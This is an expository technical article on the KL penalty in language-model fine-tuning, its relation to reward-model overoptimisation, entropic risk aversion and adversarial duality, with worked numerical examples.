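# Separating the KL penalty from risk aversion in the fine-tuning of language models

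## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty when the reward is uncertain

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. Later stages, called fine-tuning or post-training, change how it answers. One common stage trains the model to increase its score on a learned measure of quality, the reward, minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from where it was when the stage began. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the move. A single number sets the penalty's strength. In several theories, this number also represents how pessimistic training should be about rewards that may be wrong. The two roles need explaining because distance from a starting point and distrust of a reward seem like separate matters.

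### Three steps of training

The KL penalty became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the method in three steps and treats it as one part of today's longer post-training process. The textbook example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

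First, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers that its contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref. A policy assigns a probability, π(y|x), to every possible response y to a prompt x, so a language model is a policy.

Next, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x,y). Only differences between rewards are meaningful here. The difference between two responses' rewards is the log odds that a person prefers the first, so a response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred about 73% of the time.

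In the last step, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to this step "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, the last step maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where the average runs over responses drawn from the policy π, and β is the KL coefficient. The divergence is

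KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a terse one (A) and a full one (B), and the reference policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. A new policy that gives each half the time has a divergence of 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 nats (using natural logarithms). A policy that always gives B has a divergence of log 5, about 1.61 nats. If the reference policy never gave B, any policy that sometimes did would have an infinite divergence. The penalty is therefore much larger for moving probability to responses the reference policy hardly ever gives than for moving it among responses the reference policy already gives regularly.

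The best policy under this objective has a closed form. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it in a few lines. Write the divergence as an average over responses from π and divide the whole objective by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

minimise E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ].

Now define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

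where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting π* turns the expression into KL(π || π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The first is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimum.

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. When β is very large, the multiplier is close to 1 for every response and the policy stays close to the reference. When β is very small, almost all the probability goes to the highest-reward response among those the reference policy can produce. If A has a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1 in the example above, the optimal probability of B is 22% at β = 10, 40% at β = 1 and over 99.9% at β = 0.1. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving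 β. This means β has the same unit as the reward, and a value of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing the reward's scale.

Real training only approximates this optimum, and developers set β by trial. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* that the first work to apply RLHF to language models used a controller that raised β when the policy overshot a target divergence and lowered β when the policy fell short. Some recent recipes have no KL penalty. Lambert's examples from 2026 are GLM-5 and the Kimi models, which learn largely from tool use and from tasks where a program can check the answer. Checkable rewards are much less prone to the failure that the penalty guards against, so the question of how to treat an uncertain reward matters most when the reward is a learned model of human judgement.

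### Why a learned reward is doubtful

A reward model learns from a finite number of comparisons, and the people who make them disagree. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose comparisons they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 70%. Some of the error comes from differences in taste, which no reward model could remove.

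Optimisation is a second source of doubt, because the comparisons cover responses from earlier policies, while training moves the policy towards new responses that score highly. Tang, Chen and He (2026) show in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that the gap between the average learned reward and the average true reward is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data, multiplied by √(1 + χ²). Here χ² is another measure of divergence between distributions, and it grows as the policy moves away from that data. If the comparisons in the two-response example came from the reference policy, the factor would be 1.25 for the policy that splits evenly and about 2.24 for the policy that always gives B. For a policy that always gives a response the reference policy produced one time in a thousand, it would be about 32. This bound describes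 the worst case, and the actual error may be far smaller, but it shows why accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence of the reward model's accuracy on the responses a trained policy will give.

For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, a reward model may score length itself, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this as an illustration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and report having seen it in other experiments.

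### Overoptimisation and the gold-reward experiment

Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the learned reward still rises while the true reward falls. Measuring it takes many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold reward.

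The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the score from the small model kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

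Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient, β, and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty acted like early stopping. At a given distance, it let the policy reach a higher learned reward but did not measurably improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings. The gold score, which stands in for human judgement, also comes from a model of the same family as those being tested, and the experiment excludes any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

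Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They asked how far a policy should move given the amount of data behind its reward model. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Divergence beyond roughly log M is then useless or harmful, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. They tested this by selecting or reweighting responses sampled from the reference policy, without training a new one. The results fit the theory well, although for the smallest reward model a plain log M fit almost as closely.

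Probably the best intuitive argument for using one number to set both the KL penalty and the degree of risk aversion is that the less one knows about the reward, the closer the policy should stay to the reference policy. But a limit on divergence applies to the policy as a whole. It does not distinguish between a response that the reward model can score reliably and one, equally probable under the reference policy, whose score is little better than a guess. To distinguish them, training needs a measure of uncertainty for each response.

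### Two kinds of uncertainty

Reward uncertainty means not knowing the true reward of a given response. Suppose a policy writes a proof in a style that appeared in none of the comparisons used to train the reward model. The text is fixed and the proof either works or it doesn't, but the reward model's score could be badly wrong. An expert could resolve the uncertainty by checking the proof.

Outcome risk is the spread in rewards that comes from chance with known probabilities. For example, when an agent restarts a server, its operators may know from long records that one restart in twenty fails, and more data will not lower that rate. Sampling also produces outcome risk, because a policy that answers well nine times in ten has a spread of rewards even if the reward for each answer is known exactly.

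*RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) uses the older terms, epistemic uncertainty for doubt about the model and aleatory uncertainty for chance, and applies the same risk measure to both. A designer may well want to be cautious about doubt over the model but indifferent to chance. For ordinary RLHF, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) locates the uncertainty in the reward, because nothing random happens to a text once the policy has chosen its words.

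### The pessimism coefficient

Hahami and colleagues replace the single score r(x,y) with a probability distribution over possible rewards for the response. The objective still needs one number per response. Call that number the effective reward. The pessimism coefficient, θ, fixes how far below the average it lies:

effective reward = −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θr)].

Here the average is over the possible rewards of one fixed response. The formula is the entropic risk measure, which *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) traces to Howard and Matheson in 1972. It comes from expected utility theory, with the utility function u(r) = (1 − exp(−θr))/θ. This function flattens as rewards increase, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. Solving u(c) = E[u(r)] for c gives the formula, where c is the sure reward whose utility equals the average utility of the uncertain reward.

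For any positive θ, the effective reward is at most the plain average. It approaches that average as θ approaches 0 and falls to the lowest possible reward as θ goes to infinity. The coefficient has the unit of one over reward, because θr must be a pure number. A developer who multiplies all rewards by ten must therefore divide θ by ten to express the same attitude to risk. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is no agreed sign for the coefficient, and several papers write it as β, the letter used for the KL penalty in RLHF.

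For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² the formula becomes very simple. The average of exp(−θr) is then exp(−θμ + θ²σ²/2). Take the logarithm, multiply by −1/θ, and the effective reward is

μ − θσ²/2.

Suppose response A has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while response B has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2. At θ = 0, B is better by 0.5. At θ = 1, the effective rewards are 0.98 for A and 0.78 for B, so A is better. The two are equal at θ ≈ 0.71.

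When the reward isn't normally distributed, an exact value requires the full formula. For example, a response worth 2 with probability 0.9 and −3 with probability 0.1 has mean 1.5 and variance 2.25. At θ = 1 the normal shortcut gives 0.38, but the exact value is −0.76, because the shortcut ignores the distribution's skew. At θ = 5 the shortcut is too low instead, giving about −4.1 when the exact value is −2.5 and the worst possible reward is −3. Hahami and colleagues point out that the shortcut can fall below the worst possible reward, but still recommend it as a default because a handful of sampled rewards is too few to estimate the finer shape of a distribution.

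Putting the effective reward into the closed-form optimum gives, in the normal case,

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( (μ − θσ²/2) / β ).

The coefficient β divides the whole effective reward, so it controls how much any difference in effective reward between responses changes the policy. The coefficient θ multiplies only the variance, so changing it does not affect the relative odds of two responses with equal variance.

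Hahami and colleagues say that the coefficients β and θ "play distinct roles and need not coincide", but they set θ = 1/β "for simplicity", which leaves one number to choose. Other derivations start from the KL penalty alone and reach the same equality, apparently without a separate choice of θ. This raises the question of whether θ has to equal 1/β.

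## The KL penalty as a free energy, and the certainty equivalent it defines

The idea that one number can describe both how far a choice may move and how the chooser treats risk predates RLHF. One version comes from the theory of bounded rationality, which studies decision-makers who cannot examine every option. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that would be eaten by a predator before it could compare every escape route.

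### A price for deliberation

In this theory, an agent starts from a prior choice, p₀, which gives the probability of each option before any deliberation. Deliberating moves probability towards options with higher utility, and this takes work. Ortega and Braun derive the amount of work from three assumptions: the work needed to narrow down the options depends only on the probability of those that remain, the work for successive steps adds up, and the work changes steadily with that probability. Narrowing the options to a half and then to a half again must therefore take the same work as narrowing them to a quarter at once. Only a logarithm satisfies these assumptions, so the work is proportional to −log p, where p is the probability of the remaining options. The physical model is a single gas molecule in a box, since confining the molecule to a fraction p of the box's volume at constant temperature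 also takes work proportional to −log p.

When the agent ends with new probabilities p(x) instead of a single option, the average cost relative to the prior is a KL divergence. The agent then maximises

E[U(x)] − (1/λ) KL(p || p₀),

where U is the utility, the average runs over p, and λ is the inverse temperature. A larger λ makes deliberation cheaper. Ortega and Braun call this expression the free energy, after the part of a physical system's energy that can do work.

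This is the fine-tuning objective when the utility is the reward, the prior is the reference policy and β = 1/λ. The symbol β is easy to misread, because Ortega and Braun use it for the inverse temperature, as do some papers on language models, including *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025). In that notation, raising β weakens the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that fine-tuning researchers largely rediscovered the form of the optimal policy, which Todorov and Kappen had found in control theory in the 2000s.

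*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that makes the optimal choice without comparing all the options. The agent draws an option from the prior and accepts it with probability exp(λ(U − U_max)), where U_max is the highest utility available, or else draws again. The best option is always accepted if drawn. A higher λ makes the agent reject other options more often, so it needs more draws.

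The mathematics carries over to fine-tuning, but the explanation of β as scarce deliberation does not, because developers choose β mainly to limit overoptimisation, not by measuring how much computation is available to a policy. Even within the theory, the penalty is only loosely linked to real resources. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, point out that it depends only on the starting and final probabilities, whatever happens in between, so it cannot be used to weigh time against memory or power. They suggest treating the trade-off as an "as if" description of behaviour.

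### The value of the optimum

The derivation of the optimal policy π* also gives the value of the objective at that optimum. Rearranged, it shows that the objective for any policy π equals

β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*).

The second term is zero when π = π*, so the highest value the policy can reach is

V(x) = β log Z(x) = β log E_ref[ exp(r(x,y)/β) ],

where the average runs over responses from the reference policy. Any other policy falls short by β KL(π || π*).

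In economics, a certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person would accept in place of a gamble. Gottwald and Braun define the certainty equivalent of a decision not yet made as the guaranteed utility that would leave the agent indifferent between accepting that utility and making the decision, with the penalty for deciding included. V is this guaranteed utility, so an agent planning ahead can replace a set of later options with one option worth V.

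This substitution is useful for language models because they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the value of a partial response as the certainty equivalent of the values of its possible next tokens, which are worked out in the same way. Working back from complete responses gives the same V as the formula above. This depends on the total KL penalty for a decision being the same whether the agent makes it in one step or several. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, show that with other penalties from the same broad family, splitting a decision into steps can reduce the total penalty.

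### Two responses worth 0 and 1

Suppose again that the terse response A has a reward of 0 and the full response B a reward of 1, but that the reference policy now gives each response half the time. The reference policy's mean reward is then 0.5, and the optimal policy's mean reward equals its probability of giving B.

| KL coefficient β | Mean reward of the optimal policy | KL cost (β × divergence) | Certainty equivalent V | Average draws in the accept-or-reject procedure |
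|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.012 | 0.51 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.62 | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.93 | 2.00 |

The certainty equivalent is never below 0.5, because the policy can always stay at the reference policy, where it incurs no KL penalty and earns the mean reward. It moves only when the gain in expected reward exceeds the penalty. If both responses had a reward of 0.5, moving would gain nothing and V would be 0.5 at every β. The policy benefits from the spread between the rewards because it chooses the response.

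When β is large compared with the differences in reward, V is approximately the mean plus the variance divided by 2β. The variance here is 0.25, so the approximation gives 0.5125 at β = 10 and 0.625 at β = 1, both close to the exact values. At β = 0.1 it gives 1.75, which is more than the reward of either response. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) lists sensitivity to variance and all higher moments among the theory's properties. For an agent choosing among its own options, variance raises the value, so this sensitivity is not risk aversion.

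In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the formula to train models on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They estimate V for each problem from eight answers by the reference policy, then train the new policy on the difference between each new answer's reward and V. They set β = 1/2 for the estimate, so a problem that the reference policy gets right two times in eight has a V of about 0.48, almost twice the success rate of 0.25.

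Brantley and colleagues set β to 0.001 for the KL penalty. With the same β, the estimate of V would exceed 0.99 for any problem where at least one of the reference policy's eight answers was correct and would be 0 for the rest, so it would show little more than whether the reference policy had ever succeeded. They chose a larger β for the estimate to make it smoother. The two coefficients therefore address an estimation problem and do not separate risk aversion from closeness to the reference policy.

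### Negative inverse temperatures

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, also allow the inverse temperature to be negative. They add an axiom for an adversarial opponent, who gives more probability to options that the agent values less. A negative λ reverses the sign of the KL term, and the opponent minimises the objective instead of maximising it:

minimise E[U(x)] + (1/|λ|) KL(p || p₀).

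The opponent also pays for moving away from the prior, so it does not simply impose the worst outcome. The certainty equivalent keeps the same form for either sign of λ:

(1/λ) log E₀[ exp(λU(x)) ],

where the average runs over the prior.

If a hostile party chooses between A and B at λ = −1, it picks B with probability 0.27, and the certainty equivalent is 0.38. The certainty equivalent is 0.49 at λ = −0.1 and 0.07 at λ = −10. As λ goes from minus infinity to plus infinity, the certainty equivalent rises from the lowest reward to the highest, and it equals the mean at λ = 0. Ortega and colleagues interpret this increase as growing control, in the sense that a decision is worth more to an agent the more it controls the outcome.

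Replacing λ with −θ turns the certainty equivalent into the entropic risk measure, the formula for the effective reward. The pessimism coefficient is therefore the size of a negative inverse temperature. For small λ the certainty equivalent is approximately the mean plus λ/2 times the variance, so a negative λ subtracts variance. (The 2011 paper prints a minus sign in front of this term. That appears to be a slip, since the surrounding text describes variance as lowering the value.)

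One parameter thus came to represent both rationality and attitude to risk. In *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, Ortega and Braun (2012) list three interpretations of the parameter: computational effort, attitude to risk, and control over a random variable. They leave the relations among the three for later work.

For effort, they compare the agent's choice at a whole-number λ with the best of λ random draws, and prove that the difference between the two methods' choice probabilities shrinks exponentially as λ grows. The proof shows that both methods settle on the best option, so it provides little support for the comparison when λ is small. The comparison also depends on the scale of utility, because λ, like β, changes with the units of utility, while a number of draws does not.

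### Which variable the formula averages

The combined interpretation is sound only if one specifies whether the average is over the agent's own options or over something the agent does not control, such as the weather or the true quality of a response. Ortega and Braun make this distinction in the thermodynamics paper. If the average is over actions, p₀ is the agent's prior choice, which deliberation improves. If it is over observations, p₀ is a prior belief, which possible gains and losses distort. In the second case, they write, "model uncertainty and risk-aversion can be parameterized by β", where β is their symbol for λ. The table gives their interpretation of the three limits.

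| Inverse temperature λ | The variable is the agent's action | The variable is an observation |
|---|---|---|
| Plus infinity | The agent always picks the best option | The agent expects only the best outcome |
| Zero | The agent follows its prior choice without deliberating | The agent trusts its probabilities and is neutral about risk |
| Minus infinity | The agent always picks the worst option | The agent expects only the worst outcome |

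The standard decision-maker in economics picks the action with the highest expected utility and neither inflates nor discounts its probabilities. Describing it in this theory requires λ to be infinite for actions and zero for observations, so a single λ for both cannot represent even this simple case.

For example, a choice between A and B at λ = 1 has a certainty equivalent of 0.62, so it is better than a sure reward of 0.55. Now suppose there is only one response, and its true reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The numbers going into the formula are the same, but the policy cannot choose which reward turns out to be true. A risk-neutral agent values this response at 0.5 and a cautious one with θ = 1 values it at 0.38, so both prefer the sure 0.55. An agent that wrongly kept using the formula with λ = 1 would value the response at 0.62 and take the gamble.

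Ortega and Braun discuss this mistake in the 2011 paper. They call an agent with positive inverse temperatures for both its actions and its environment risk-seeking, because it "considers the move of the environment as if it was his own move". Using one KL coefficient with the same sign for both variables therefore makes the agent optimistic about everything it cannot control.

Ortega and colleagues (2015) seem to disagree when they write that for planning it is irrelevant whether the agent or someone else makes a decision. This is correct once each decision has been assigned an inverse temperature, because only its certainty equivalent then affects earlier choices. A positive λ may be appropriate for a friendly partner's move as well as for the agent's own. But choosing the sign of λ requires knowing who or what determines the outcome, and whether that person or process favours the agent.

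An observer who doesn't know the rewards cannot infer the sign of λ from behaviour either. Ortega and colleagues show that any non-zero λ can be replaced with any other without changing the choice probabilities or the certainty equivalent, if the utilities change to match. In the example, a helpful chooser at λ = 1 gives B 73% of the time, and the decision is worth 0.62. A hostile chooser at λ = −1 would produce the same probability and value if A were worth 1.24 and B 0.24.

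In fine-tuning, the policy chooses the response, so the response has inverse temperature 1/β, which is positive. The policy does not choose the true reward of a finished response, so caution about that reward requires a negative inverse temperature, −θ. Setting θ = 1/β gives the two variables inverse temperatures of equal size and opposite sign. Ortega and Braun's theory allows any pair of sizes, including this one, so the equality needs a separate argument.

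## The adversary implied by the KL penalty

One possible argument for the tied rule is that the KL penalty is already a form of pessimism. A policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty is also the best policy in a game where an opponent changes the rewards after seeing the policy, and β limits how far the opponent can change them. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* derives this game for a single decision. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extend it to sequences of decisions and work out which changes the opponent may make. This opponent, called the implicit adversary, is a mathematical construct and does not alter the rewards during training.

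### From penalty to game

The derivation uses convex duality. The KL divergence is a convex function of the policy's probabilities, so its graph is bowl-shaped and never dips below any of its tangent planes. Its height at a given policy is therefore the height of the highest tangent plane there. Each plane has one slope per response, and these slopes become the changes to the rewards, written Δr. For the KL penalty this gives

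β KL(π || π_ref) = max over Δr of { E_π[Δr] − β( E_ref[exp(Δr/β)] − 1 ) },

where E_π averages over responses from the policy and E_ref over responses from the reference policy.

To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to Δr for a single response. The derivative is π(y|x) − π_ref(y|x) exp(Δr/β), which is zero when

Δr(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

With this choice, π_ref exp(Δr/β) equals π for every response. The policy's probabilities sum to 1, so the term in β vanishes. E_π[Δr] is β times the KL divergence, as required.

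The fine-tuning objective subtracts the penalty, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

E_π[r] − β KL(π || π_ref) = min over Δr of { E_π[r − Δr] + β( E_ref[exp(Δr/β)] − 1 ) }.

The policy tries to make the right-hand side large and the adversary tries to make it small. A positive Δr lowers a response's reward and a negative one raises it. The last term is the price the adversary pays, which grows exponentially with the size of a cut. (Ortega and Lee scale the price differently, which shifts every Δr by the same constant.)

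Brekelmans and colleagues replace the price with a limit. The adversary may choose any perturbations that satisfy

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(Δr(x,y)/β) ≤ 1.

Both papers use β for the inverse temperature, so their exponent is β times Δr.

A short calculation confirms that the limit and the price give the same result. For any perturbation,

E_π[Δr] − β KL(π || π_ref) = β E_π[ log( π_ref exp(Δr/β) / π ) ] ≤ β log Σ_y π_ref exp(Δr/β),

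because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. If the perturbation is within the limit, the right-hand side is at most zero. No allowed perturbation can therefore lower the policy's expected reward by more than the KL penalty, and Δr = β log(π/π_ref) lowers it by exactly that amount. The penalised objective is the policy's expected reward in the worst allowed case. It is also a guarantee: if the true reward is anywhere in the allowed set, the policy earns at least the value of the objective.

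The same approach works for other penalties. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a version for any objective that is concave in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. They also prove that the best policy under the penalised objective is optimal for the adversary's worst-case reward without the penalty. The two-response example shows that, in the KL case, this second result is weaker than it sounds.

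### Indifference between responses

In the earlier example, the terse response A has a reward of 0, the full response B has a reward of 1, and the reference policy gives each half the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives B with probability 0.731. The adversary lowers B's reward by log(0.731/0.5) = 0.38 and raises A's by 0.62, so both responses are now worth 0.62, the certainty equivalent V from the previous section.

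The table shows the adversary's best reply to this policy and to three others at β = 1.

| Policy's probability of B | Perturbed reward of A | Perturbed reward of B | Average perturbed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the reference policy) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.731 (the optimum) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 1.61 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The two perturbed rewards are equal only at the optimum. Ortega and Lee prove that they are always equal there and relate this to game theory, where a player who randomises in equilibrium must be indifferent among the options they randomise over. If one response still had a higher reward after the adversary's move, the policy could be improved by giving that response more often. A policy that gives B nine times in ten gives it too often, because A's perturbed reward is then higher than B's. Randomising protects against the adversary,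 since the policy that always gives B has the highest learned reward but also the lowest worst case.

The adversary's perturbation gives every response the same reward, so every policy is optimal for the perturbed reward. Husain and colleagues' second result therefore holds for the KL-penalised policy but does not distinguish it from other policies.

### A larger coefficient allows a stronger adversary

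Any perturbation that satisfies the limit at one value of β also satisfies it at every larger value. The limit also caps the cut to a single response at β log(1/π_ref(y|x)), because no term of the sum can exceed 1. The cap is 0.69β for a response that the reference policy gives half the time and 6.9β for one it gives one time in a thousand. As β approaches zero, the cap falls to zero for every response the reference policy can give. As β goes to infinity, the adversary can make cuts of any size if increases to other responses balance them on average under the reference policy.

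Against the optimal policy in the example, the adversary lowers B's reward by 0.07 at β = 0.1, by 0.38 at β = 1 and by 0.49 at β = 10. The total loss it causes equals the KL penalty, which rises from 0.07 to 0.11 and then falls to 0.01. The loss is small at β = 10, even though the adversary is powerful, because the policy has hardly moved from the reference policy and there is little for the adversary to exploit.

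Under the tied rule θ = 1/β, raising β makes the policy less pessimistic about uncertain rewards but makes the KL penalty's implicit adversary stronger. The explicit pessimism of Hahami and colleagues also has an adversary, which shifts probability among the possible rewards of one response. It incurs a penalty of β for each nat of the shift, so a larger β weakens it. The duality is a sound reading of the KL penalty, but it does not support setting θ = 1/β.

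Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the implicit adversary in a small grid world, where an agent earns 5 for picking up a pill, loses 1 for stepping in water and gets nothing otherwise. They trained the agent at three strengths of regularisation, with a uniform reference policy over the four moves, and used each trained policy to compute the worst-case perturbation to the reward for each move. In the square to the left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right onto the pill and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. With strong regularisation, the agent spreads its moves widely and hedges against large cuts in reward, but its objective value is lower. With weak regularisation, it moves almost deterministically and the perturbations are small.

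The example also shows that the perturbations have little to do with likely mistakes in the reward function. The adversary raises the reward for moving towards the water because the policy avoids those moves, but a designer of this grid has no reason to suspect that their original reward is too low.

### Whether more regularisation makes a policy more robust

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about β. They study maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness (β times the policy's entropy) instead of subtracting a penalty for distance from a reference policy. They too show that the objective equals a worst case over a set of rewards. In an appendix, however, they find that a larger β shrinks this set, which they describe as somewhat surprising. This result is also in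 tension with their main text, where a larger β protects against a wider range of changes to the environment.

The disagreement comes from a constant. For n actions and a uniform reference policy, the KL divergence is log n minus the entropy, so the two objectives differ by β log n. This constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but it changes the objective's value and therefore the guarantee. In the two-response example at β = 1, the entropy objective has a maximum value of 1.31, which is higher than either response's learned reward. A guarantee of 1.31 can hold only if the true rewards are higher than the learned ones, and the corresponding adversary raises A's reward by 1.31 and B's by 0.31. The adversary's set doesn't include the learned rewards themselves. Subtracting log 2, or 0.69, from the guarantee and from both reward changes gives the KL version, with a guarantee of 0.62 and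 a cut to B's reward.

Brekelmans and colleagues therefore recommend analysing entropy bonuses as KL penalties with a uniform reference policy. The set then contains the original rewards and grows with β. This convention is more useful because a designer worries mainly about rewards that turn out lower than expected. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) study a bonus that encourages an agent to visit many different states. They subtract the same kind of constant and also find that the set grows.

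A policy whose guarantee covers a larger set of rewards is not necessarily better. As β rises from 0.1 to 10 in the example, the guarantee covers more rewards but falls from 0.93 to 0.51, barely more than the reference policy's 0.5. A fairer comparison holds the adversary fixed. Against the adversary for β = 1, the policies trained at β = 0.1, 1 and 10 get 0.31, 0.62 and 0.52 respectively. Too much regularisation lowers the worst case as well as the average. Eysenbach and Levine similarly observe that a policy may have to do nothing to be robust to everything.

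The size of the set is also a poor measure because many of the rewards in it are equivalent. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) show in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the usual sets, including the one from the KL penalty, contain families of rewards that rank all policies identically. In their smallest example, two actions lead to the same next state, and each has a reward between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so the square of possible rewards reduces to a line. They prove that keeping one reward from each family leaves the worst case unchanged.

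The experiments favour some regularisation, though their tasks differ considerably from fine-tuning. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then displaced the puck partway through. Only the policy trained with the largest entropy coefficient coped with the larger displacements. They also report that maximum-entropy training did well on the worst-case reward in four control tasks, while standard training did not. The second result is nearly circular, because the expected worst-case reward is the ordinary reward plus the policy's entropy, and maximum-entropy training maximises a weighted sum of the same two terms.

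Ashlag and colleagues ran a more independent test by moving the goal in a grid after training. Agents with an entropy bonus found it more often than agents without one, and adding the bonus for visiting many states helped further. An agent that wanders is more likely to find a moved goal. It is less clear that a language model benefits in the same way from spreading its probability over more responses, since a user usually sees only one of them.

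### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only rewards inside the allowed set, and many ordinary mistakes in a reward model put the true reward outside it. Suppose the reward model is right about A but overrates B by 0.5, so that B is really worth 0.5. At β = 1 the sum is 0.5 exp(0.5) + 0.5, or 1.32, which is over the limit. The policy trained on the learned reward then earns 0.37 on average, well below the 0.62 that the objective seemed to guarantee. The true reward also falls outside the set whenever a reward model overrates some responses the reference policy can give and underrates none. This is because every allowed perturbation leaves the reference policy's average reward the same or higher, so the adversary can lower the reward for some responses only by raising it for others.

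Ashlag and colleagues give the adversary an extra budget ε, which extends the guarantee to worse errors. In the notation used here, the limit becomes β log Σ π_ref exp(Δr/β) ≤ ε, and the guarantee falls by ε. Covering the error in B's reward requires a budget of 0.28 and lowers the guarantee to 0.34, just under the 0.37 that the policy receives. But ε is a constant in the objective, so changing it does not change the best policy. It describes how much error a given policy can tolerate, but cannot control pessimism separately.

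A more serious problem for fine-tuning is that the perturbation β log(π/π_ref) depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. At the optimum, the adversary cuts each reward by the learned reward minus V, so it cuts a reliable score and an equally high but unreliable one by the same amount.

The implicit adversary also cannot reverse a preference. It reduces a high-scoring response's advantage only enough to produce a tie. If two responses are equally probable under the reference policy, the optimal policy therefore always produces the one with the higher learned reward more often. Explicit pessimism can reverse this order when the higher reward is much less certain.

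Statistical theory supports the same conclusion. Several papers study how large a fixed dataset a learner needs to choose well under a KL penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) summarises the results for the divergence used in RLHF. Methods that use the estimated reward with no pessimism beyond the KL penalty have fast-rate guarantees when the data cover every policy under consideration, or when the data cover the reference policy and the designer accepts a data requirement that can grow exponentially with 1/β. Methods that lower the estimate where data are scarce need data covering only one good policy, and their data requirement grows only polynomially with 1/β.

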